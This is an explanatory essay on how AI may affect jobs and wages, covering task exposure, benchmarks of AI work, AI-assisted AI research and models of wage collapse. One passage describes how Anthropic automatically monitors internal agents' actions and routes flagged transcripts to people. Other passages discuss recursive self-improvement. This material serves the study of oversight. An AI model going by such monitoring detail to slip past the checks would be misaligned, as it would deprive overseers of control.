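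Machines that complement a person's work can make that work more valuable, as a model by the economist Michael Kremer shows. In his model, a product fails if any step in making it fails. Suppose there are ten steps, and nine of them each succeed 90 percent of the time. All nine succeed together only 39 percent of the time. If the worker who does the tenth step raises her own reliability from 90 to 99 percent, the share of good products rises by 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose machines make the other nine steps 99 percent reliable, so that all nine succeed together 91 percent of the time. The same improvement by the worker then adds 8.2 points. Automation has more than doubled the value of her improvement, so an employer has reason to pay more for it. But she benefits only if she still has a step to do, and her pay will rise little if many other people can do that step just as well.

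If computers replace routine tasks, middle-paid jobs should make up a smaller share of employment, because many are office and factory jobs that involve a lot of routine work. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. The share of middle-paid jobs also fell in all sixteen European countries that Autor discusses, by between 4.9 and 14.9 percentage points from 1993 to 2010. Such a widespread pattern suggests a common cause, and computers are a good candidate. But Autor warns against attributing it to them alone, since trade, union membership and minimum wages changed over the same decades.

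Not everyone who left a middle-paid job moved to a better-paid one. Jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale, so much of the new work paid poorly. A displaced clerk can become a cleaner within days but needs years of study to become an accountant. Wages in manual service jobs rose in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, but fell after 2000 even as the number of these jobs grew. Autor suspects they fell because people who had lost middle-paid jobs were competing for this work.

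Autor expected flexibility, judgement and common sense to remain hard for machines, though he recognised that machine learning was an exception to the rule that programmers must know the steps of a task. He gave writing a persuasive paragraph as an example of a task people understand only tacitly, and language models now do this routinely.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Job titles are the most direct evidence of new work. Tawil's figure, that 60 percent of jobs are in professions newer than 1940, matches the result of a 2024 study by Autor and several colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. According to Zaruko's *The Full Picture*, which charts that result, eight new fields that can be traced separately employ only 7.1 percent of the workforce. If both figures are right, most new work is spread over hundreds of smaller occupations, and even a well-informed person in 1940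 could not have listed them. So an economist's failure to name the new jobs of 2060 is not a good reason to think there won't be new ones.

The 60 percent figure may overstate how much work is new, because a new title can describe work that is mostly old. A web designer, for example, arranges words and pictures on a page, much as a commercial artist did in 1940. The figure also doesn't show that automation created the new jobs. Some of them exist because people became richer, lived longer or spent more years at school. And it doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. Someone who lost an assembly-line job in 1980 may not have been able to become a web designer later.

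### How much the past can prove

People have predicted mass unemployment before and been wrong. Autor quotes a 1961 *Time* article warning that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs and that new industries had few openings for unskilled workers. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission to study the problem. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment has since risen and fallen with the economy, with no apparent long-run increase.

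This history is strong evidence that an economy can absorb a great deal of automation, but much weaker evidence that it always will. Each time, people kept some tasks that machines couldn't do, customers wanted more of what those tasks produced, and new tasks appeared. If AI weakens those conditions, it will matter little how many earlier waves ended well. Autor thinks commentators usually exaggerate how far machines replace people, but he also writes that no fundamental economic law guarantees every adult a living.

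Even the reassuring commission thought people would need help adjusting. It recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families, government jobs for people who could find no other work, and two years of free education at a community or vocational college. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* draws a lesson from the weavers that is also partly political. Automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected, and even if AI creates new tasks, workers will need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

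Handloom weavers had little bargaining power, and better work came too late for many of them. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was nearly 50 when railways began to create well-paid jobs.

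## In what ways does AI differ from earlier automation?

Earlier automation left work for people because each machine could do only some tasks, and because new tasks kept appearing that people did better. People who expect AI to be different usually point to four features. AI can do tasks whose rules nobody can write down, one system can work in many occupations, a skill learned once can be copied any number of times, and AI can help invent things, including better AI. If earlier machines had these features to a lesser extent, AI differs from them only in degree. To differ in kind, AI would have to remove one of the conditions that protected people's work in the past.

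### Tasks whose rules nobody can write down

In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) contrasts AI with a robot that bolts fenders onto cars by following written instructions. AI learns from examples instead, which gets around Polanyi's paradox. Barr thinks this could vastly expand the tasks machines can do, especially if companies combine AI with robots or cars.

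Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do much of its work. The simplest measures count the tasks that AI can help with. Anthropic, in its Economic Index report on how people use Claude, also takes account of how often Claude succeeds at each task and how important the task is to the job. A simple version of the calculation is

exposure = w₁c₁s₁ + w₂c₂s₂ + … + wₖcₖsₖ

where w is a task's share of the job, c is 1 if people use Claude for the task and 0 if they don't, and s is Claude's success rate. Suppose a paralegal's job is 20 percent summarising documents, 30 percent drafting contracts and 50 percent meeting clients. Claude succeeds at 90 percent of the summaries and half of the contracts, and nobody uses it for the meetings. Counting tasks gives an exposure of two thirds, but the weighted measure gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 33 percent.

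By the weighted measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Computers have been taking over routine work like data entry for decades, but AI is also reaching jobs that take judgement, such as designing databases. Earlier computers mostly displaced people in the middle of the pay scale, but Barr cites research suggesting that AI could automate well-paid information work and raise the relative demand for lower-paid work.

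These measures don't show whether a task is missing from the data because Claude can't do it or because nobody has tried using Claude for it. Claude's success rate also falls as tasks take longer, so a high score on an occupation's short tasks may not carry over to its long ones.

AI differs in kind from earlier automation in how it replaces unwritten skills. Training removes the need for engineers to find a new way to do each job, except in work that leaves no record and takes years to judge. The best argument against this difference is that earlier machines replaced unwritten skills too, by changing the task. A washing machine gives every shirt the same hot water, soap and tumbling, so nobody had to write down how a laundress judged a stained shirt. But engineers had to find a new method for each job, and for a lot of office work they never found one.

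### One system for many occupations

A power loom can only weave, but a single language model can draft a contract, check a budget and write a program. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, tried to measure how well models do across such different jobs. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, 30 from each, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work.

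Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their work and improving at a roughly steady rate. Models also did better with more background information. OpenAI has an interest in good scores, but it published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, along with an automatic grader, so others can check how the test works.

GDPval scores finished pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and leaves out much of the work around them. Thirty tasks can cover most of the activities in a job description and still miss most of what makes the job difficult. An accountant, for example, also has to decide which piece of work to do first, find out what the client actually wants, notice that last year's figures are missing, and explain an unwelcome result to someone who may argue.

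The Remote Labor Index is harder because it uses whole freelance projects. When it came out, the best system could fully automate only 2.5 percent of them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from the software around the models, which the testers improved at the same time. Progress has still been very fast, but the best of these systems failed on about five projects in six.

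Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tests them on projects that would take weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of files. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led, followed by GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 85 points more than its predecessor. Under the usual rating formula, a model with that lead would win about 62 percent of direct comparisons. These ratings show which model is better, but not whether a model's work is good enough for a client to pay for.

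Electricity and the personal computer were also general-purpose technologies, but somebody had to design a lamp, a loom or a spreadsheet program before people could use either one for a particular job. A language model needs much less of this preparation, and often just a request in ordinary words. This is a large difference of degree. It could become a difference in kind if one system did the whole of most jobs, but the results on freelance projects show that AI is still far from doing that.

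### Skills that pass to every copy

A developer who has trained one AI model can run thousands of copies, because the model's skills are stored in its weights, which are a computer file. When a telephone operator retired, by contrast, her replacement had to learn the job from the beginning. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nobody has shown that one agent does the work of one employee, so the 30,000 agents don't by themselves confirm the first part of that forecast.

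Trained models can copy skills that nobody could write down, which earlier technologies could not do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how efficiently AI systems improve, describes writing, printing and digital networks as ways to preserve what people have learned and save others from repeating the work. A book, however, passes on instructions that the reader still has to practise. Ordinary software comes closer to copying a skill, since every copy of a spreadsheet program adds up equally well. But a bank that could install the same payroll program in every branch had no way to copy the judgment of its best loan officer.

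The cost of running the copies is the main reason for doubt. Suppose 1,000 people need to learn a skill, at $20,000 each for training and $50,000 a year in pay. Teaching the skill to a model costs $50 million once, and each copy then costs either $50 or $300 in computing for each of 250 working days. If one copy does the work of one person, the first year costs this much:

| Workers or copies | People | Copies at $50 a day | Copies at $300 a day |
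|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $50.0 million | $50.1 million |
| 1,000 | $70 million | $62.5 million | $125 million |
| 10,000 | $700 million | $175 million | $800 million |

Cheap copying may not be enough to make AI cost less than people, as these invented figures illustrate. If computing costs $50 a day per copy, the copies cost less than people once there are about 870 of them. At $300 a day, they cost more no matter how many there are, because each copy's computing costs more than a person's pay and training.

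Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day in late August. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000. OpenAI evidently thinks the work is worth it, but few employers could spend that much on each member of staff. A researcher may run several agents at once, in which case each agent costs less, and computing tends to get cheaper.

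Supervising AI agents also takes resources. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action that those 30,000 agents take, and Raj reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. The company's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person. People couldn't read the rest, so a company that copies AI workers on this scale must also automate their supervision.

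Copying an AI model's weights differs in kind from training people. Earlier software could also be copied, but AI extends that advantage to a much wider range of skills. The advantage is smaller in jobs that depend on knowledge of one workplace, because today's copies don't learn continually.

### AI that does AI research

Barr thinks AI may become an "invention in the method of invention", a technology that makes research itself more productive. He already sees it contributing to the discovery of drugs and materials, but he says the same of personal computers, which have been improving research for about fifty years. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a 2025 workshop on automated AI research regarded AI as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. Computers helped researchers long before today's AI, but a system that did most of the research on its own successor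 would be new.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how close AI is to doing AI research and development on its own. Its index uses a scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

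IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how the company got these numbers. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind its level. Anthropic therefore relied on its own models to grade its own models, and no one outside the company has repeated the analysis.

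An index with fixed levels can also rise faster than the underlying ability. Suppose level 4 allows one interruption, and a quarter of tasks needed a person to step in twice in February but only once in August. The share of tasks at level 4 would rise from zero to 25 percent, even though people were stepping in only slightly less. The direction of Anthropic's figures is believable, since the company's spending and staff reports point the same way, but the index doesn't measure how much faster its research now goes.

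OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly objects that this number measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

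When AI speeds up one part of research, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because people do it and Claude now writes so much. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes ten times faster, the change takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the change would be finished only five times as fast.

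### Can agents do open-ended research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites public benchmarks as part of the evidence that AI can contribute to research. In one benchmark, AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the test. But the AI is given the paper, data and code, so someone else has already chosen the research question.

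In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part that this leaves out. They gave AI agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is facing data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

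The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in the rented computers. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

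The agents responded poorly when an idea failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours, and never made another fundamental change of direction. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism, which was often right, but they responded by adding qualifications to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. Each had spent less than half of its $3,000 when it stopped.

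The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the failures recurred, though this time the agent ran out of money in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its help with this kind of research.

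These results don't contradict the success of the Claude agents that improved training methods on the weak-to-strong task, because those agents had a score to raise. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development consists of raising scores. If most of it does, agents could speed up progress a great deal while remaining poor at choosing which questions to study.

### Could AI's help with AI research feed on itself?

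A better model could help researchers build an even better one, and so on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more staff or training computers.

The feedback has to overcome the fact that improvements get harder to find. The efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing they need to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has been tripling too. At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency has to bring at least 1 percent more research effort, or progress will slow down unless companies add people and computers. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

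return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, on which a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The remaining term, r, is how much one extra point increases effective research effort, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

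Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding tools had no clear effect on productivity, while Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, whereas 15 percent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. At 9 percent, each 1 percent gain in efficiency brings only about 0.6 percent more research effort, so the feedback helps but can't yet keep progress accelerating by itself.

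The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people estimated their own productivity and coding is only part of research. This makes the conclusion more likely to hold for the period as a whole. It is less certain for the next year, because the 9 percent is an average and recent models have probably helped more per point than older ones. Better algorithms may also make little difference without larger training computers, so a shortage of chips could weaken the feedback.

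In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates what such an acceleration could lead to. If AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, growth in the model would become infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign of very strong feedback in the model. The simulation also assumes fully automated software research, while Anthropic's own index found no fully automated research of any kind.

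Cunningham and colleagues think AI may first accelerate in narrow skills, such as improving code against a measurable target, while the abilities most employers need advance more slowly. The agents that raised scores but couldn't rescue a failing research project fit this description. For now, AI used in AI research differs in degree from earlier research tools, although the degree is changing within months. A system that improved its successors faster than improvements got harder to find would differ in kind, because no earlier machine has done that.

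### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the best-known argument against treating AI as exceptional. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the comparison of AI to a separate species that is highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They use "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat AI. Someone could accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

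*AI as Normal Technology* bases much of its argument on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies this to law firms. Building a better language model is invention, and turning it into a legal research tool is innovation. Getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion, which depends on habits, rules and organisations as much as on the tool. In slides for a talk, Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, adds that tests of models don't measure whether the products built on them are useful. The gap between AI systems' scores on GDPval and on whole freelance projects supports him.

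Electricity is their best precedent. Barr explains that factories gained much of the benefit only after their owners redesigned them, which took decades. Although electricity was a general technology with enormous effects, it spread only as fast as people could reorganise their work. In February 2026, Barr thought the evidence on AI fitted an ordinary general-purpose technology at an early stage, though he did not rule out something more extreme.

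Narayanan and Kapoor have since written *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct common misunderstandings of their position, and are turning their essay into a book. Both also worked on the 2026 study of research agents, which discloses that some of its core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The study nevertheless reports that agents can do the engineering for AI research, and that in an earlier experiment agents built and released an iPhone app on their own. There is still disagreement about how much judgement and originality the rest of AI research needs, and how soon AI will have them.

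Critics answer that comparing AI to electricity hides how large the changes could be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right. The paper also warns that superintelligent AI would require urgent work on safety and regulation.

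A better answer is that the researchers who build a model can start using it the same day, while a law firm has to find, buy and learn to trust a new tool. Willison guesses that spending on agents at OpenAI jumped in late July because staff had gained access to the model that the company released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the model was changing research inside the company before any outside customer had it. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms, even if it lasted years, would then do little to hold back AI research.

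AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it, which electric motors could not, and this weakens the comparison with electrification. Barr says the Federal Reserve has used AI to translate old computer code, and that it halved the time needed for one project to update hundreds of databases. But the Federal Reserve's staff still set the limits on how it could use AI, and translating old code is one of the easier parts of reorganising an institution. The institution also has to persuade the people whose jobs will change, and decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake.

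Cunningham and colleagues point out that even AI companies depend on the outside world. Local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Agents may help design the next model within days, but running it requires data centres, which local residents can block.

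## If machines can learn new jobs too, will people still find work?

People found work after earlier waves of automation partly because new tasks kept appearing that people could learn and machines could not. If AI systems learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people, people would lose this advantage. A company that invented a new kind of job could give it to a machine on the first day. The reinstatement effect would then fail even if the economy produced as many new jobs as ever.

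New jobs may also be made up of old tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing the expression on a student's face. Its example of a new job is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for language models. This job consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the reply and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. If every new job is a new combination of old small tasks, a machine that can do all of those tasks can also do jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

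A machine can be good at every step and still be bad at combining them, as the research agents were when their first ideas failed. If Korinek and Suh count keeping track of a plan as one more small task, their argument applies only to machines that can do that too, and current systems can't do it reliably.

### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He expected people to lose their place as the most important input to production, much as farm horses lost theirs to tractors. Horses had remained useful after earlier inventions. Railways, for example, increased the demand for horses to carry goods to and from stations, so the effects of earlier inventions were a poor guide to what would happen to horses later.

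The best reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that horses mostly supplied pulling power and could learn little else, while a farmhand who lost his work to a tractor could learn to drive or repair one. But this reply depends on people staying better than machines at learning new work, which is the point in dispute.

Unlike horses, people also own houses, shares and pensions, and they can vote to tax the owners of machines. This could keep them out of poverty if wages fell, though it wouldn't bring the wages back. People are customers too, and some want a person to do certain kinds of work.

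The comparison with horses is most useful for thinking about whether work covers a worker's upkeep. A horse could still pull a cart in 1950, but people would often have paid less for that work than the horse cost to feed. People will probably always be able to do something useful, but it is less certain that the work will pay enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer this worry with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose an office has one AI system and one employee, Maria, and the AI system is better than she is at every task.

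| | Letters written in an hour | Calls answered in an hour | Letters given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Maria | 2 | 4 | ½ |

The office has four calls to answer. If the AI system answers them, it spends 12 minutes on the calls and writes 48 letters in the remaining time, while Maria writes two, for a total of 50. If Maria answers them, the AI system writes 60 letters. The office gains ten letters by giving Maria the task where her disadvantage is smaller. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to the idea that a superintelligent AI would be to people as people are to ants. Some argue that even such an AI might gain from trading with people, because anything it does uses resources it could have used for something else.

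The price of the AI system limits what Maria can earn. In an hour she saves the office 12 minutes of the system's time. If the system costs $50 an hour, the office will pay her at most $10 an hour. If the price falls to $5, it will pay her at most $1, even though she still has a comparative advantage in answering calls. At that price, if her desk and supervision cost $2 an hour, the office won't employ her at all. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade when trading costs nothing, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food and rent.

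### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every useful kind of work with computers, including physical work through machines that they control. He also assumes that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit. Once computers do all the essential work, a worker who competes with them earns

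wage = A × computing needed to replace the worker

where A is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. Suppose it takes 3,000 units to replace an electrician for an hour, and each unit produces one cent's worth of goods. Her wage is then $30 an hour. No company would pay more, because it could use the computing instead. If one company paid less, another would offer more, since hiring her frees computing worth $30.

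In the model, A falls as computing becomes plentiful but then levels off, because extra computing always produces something of value, so wages don't fall to zero. If computers also do scientific research, each unit of computing produces more over time, and wages rise too, though more slowly than output. In either case, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so the economy is still far from the one he describes. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second, far more than all human brains combined. But nobody knows whether an AI system needs as much computing as a brain to do the same job.

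Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy, logistics and science as examples. He calls other work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, "supplementary". If a bottleneck task were left entirely to people, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it became worthwhile. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

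This is consistent with Ricardo, although one might expect people and AI each to specialise. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's own example only one of the two countries has to specialise. A country with enough resources can produce both goods and set their relative prices, and AI is in that country's position here.

He also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before computing. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much there as they used to. In an efficient economy this move can't raise total output, so those workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it.

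The guarantee compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing, so workers could still earn less than they do today. Total wages can also fall during the transition if software suddenly becomes able to do a task, and wages in a single occupation can fall even when the total rises. Most importantly, the zone needs land and energy. If AI companies bid up the prices of these, the workers may not be able to live as they did before. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of such resources, which may be true of energy but is less plausible for land near a city.

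### Tasks ranked by complexity

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up if computers can do everything. Korinek and Suh also consider the transition and the possibility that computers can never do some tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which keeps rising.

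Wages stay high as long as workers are scarcer than machines, which means

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is the number of workers, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The condition holds when there is more capital per automated task than there are workers per remaining task. As automation advances, capital is spread over more tasks and workers over fewer.

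The effect also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An elasticity below 1 means that tasks are poor substitutes. Applying Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with ten units of capital for every worker and an elasticity of 0.5 gives these results, with output and wages both set at 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Average wage | Labour share |
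|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, automation first raises wages a great deal, then erases the whole gain. As automation rises from 70 to 90 percent, output grows by half while the average wage falls by three quarters. Because wages rise until shortly before they collapse, decades of rising wages are poor evidence that more automation will raise them again.

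The table holds capital fixed. In reality people invest, and more machines per worker push wages up again, so the result depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to workers shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent wages eventually collapse. The simulations are more useful for showing that automation can go fast enough to hurt wages than for the exact thresholds, because the same values imply that a fully automated economy would grow by 18 percent a year.

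The long-run outcome depends on whether task complexity has a maximum. If tasks can be arbitrarily complex and enough of them are very complex, people always have work that machines can't yet do, and wages can rise forever. If complexity has a maximum, machines reach it after a finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh's main argument for a maximum is that the brain has limited computing power, so no task that people can do requires unlimited computing.

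They simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent. In the second, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. In the third, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI takes over many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) personally judged that each of the first three had more than a 10 percent chance.

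"Collapse" here means that a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. The model has one typical household that owns all the capital, so the household gets richer even as its wages fall. People who own little besides their ability to work would not get richer.

Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even in the first scenario. They peak after about ten years if the owners of that resource receive a tenth of all income. If AI also speeds up research, every worker and machine becomes more productive, and wages can rise rapidly again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but have no model that combines them.

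### The case for lasting bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the remaining human tasks to hold back the economy for a long time. They call these tasks weak links, because output depends most on whichever tasks the economy does worst. In a simple version of their formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and all tasks equally important, total output is

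Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

where y is the output of each task. Suppose people do every task and each y is 1, so Y is also 1. Machines then start doing half the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/y falls to zero, so the average falls to ½ and total output only doubles. Amdahl's law limits the speedup of research in the same way.

This leaves the replaced workers idle. If they move to the other half of the tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets twice as many workers and y rises to 2. The average of 1/y is then ¼, and output quadruples. The average wage quadruples too, because the machines' output is free and all income goes to the workers.

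| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the replaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

The elasticity therefore matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, mainly because studies of capital and labour typically find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also note that computing power has grown vastly since 2000, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 percent, as one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for the other things the economy needs. But those computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so the figures may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can take on new ones.

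With an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free automation of a third of the economy, roughly all mental work, would raise output by only 18 percent. In that calculation, the replaced workers stay idle. If they made up half the workforce and moved successfully into the remaining work, output would rise by about 48 percent under the same formula. An accountant can't become a good electrician in a week, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow.

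*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that large gains will not come until machines can do the vast majority of the "weak links," the tasks that limit overall output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI follows past patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060.

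Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones presented in a talk. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider, so part of the dispute is about AI rather than economics.

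Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation also rests on weak evidence. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". From the answers, they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

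Weak links can delay the collapse of wages and make the remaining human work very valuable, but they don't stop machines from learning that work. Restrepo's argument applies here, because the more a bottleneck is worth, the more people will spend on automating it. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that seem likely to stay human for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Checking AI's work may be another. If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever, people would still supply a scarce input to everything else, and growth would eventually depend on how fast they got better at those tasks.

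### Can wages rise while workers' share falls?

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share more often raises the average wage than lowers it, though many take it as a sign that workers are losing. The wage can rise because output per worker can grow by more than the share shrinks. They prove that, under their assumptions, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the wage.

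They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for instance from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, would go with a 2.4 percent rise in the average wage. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

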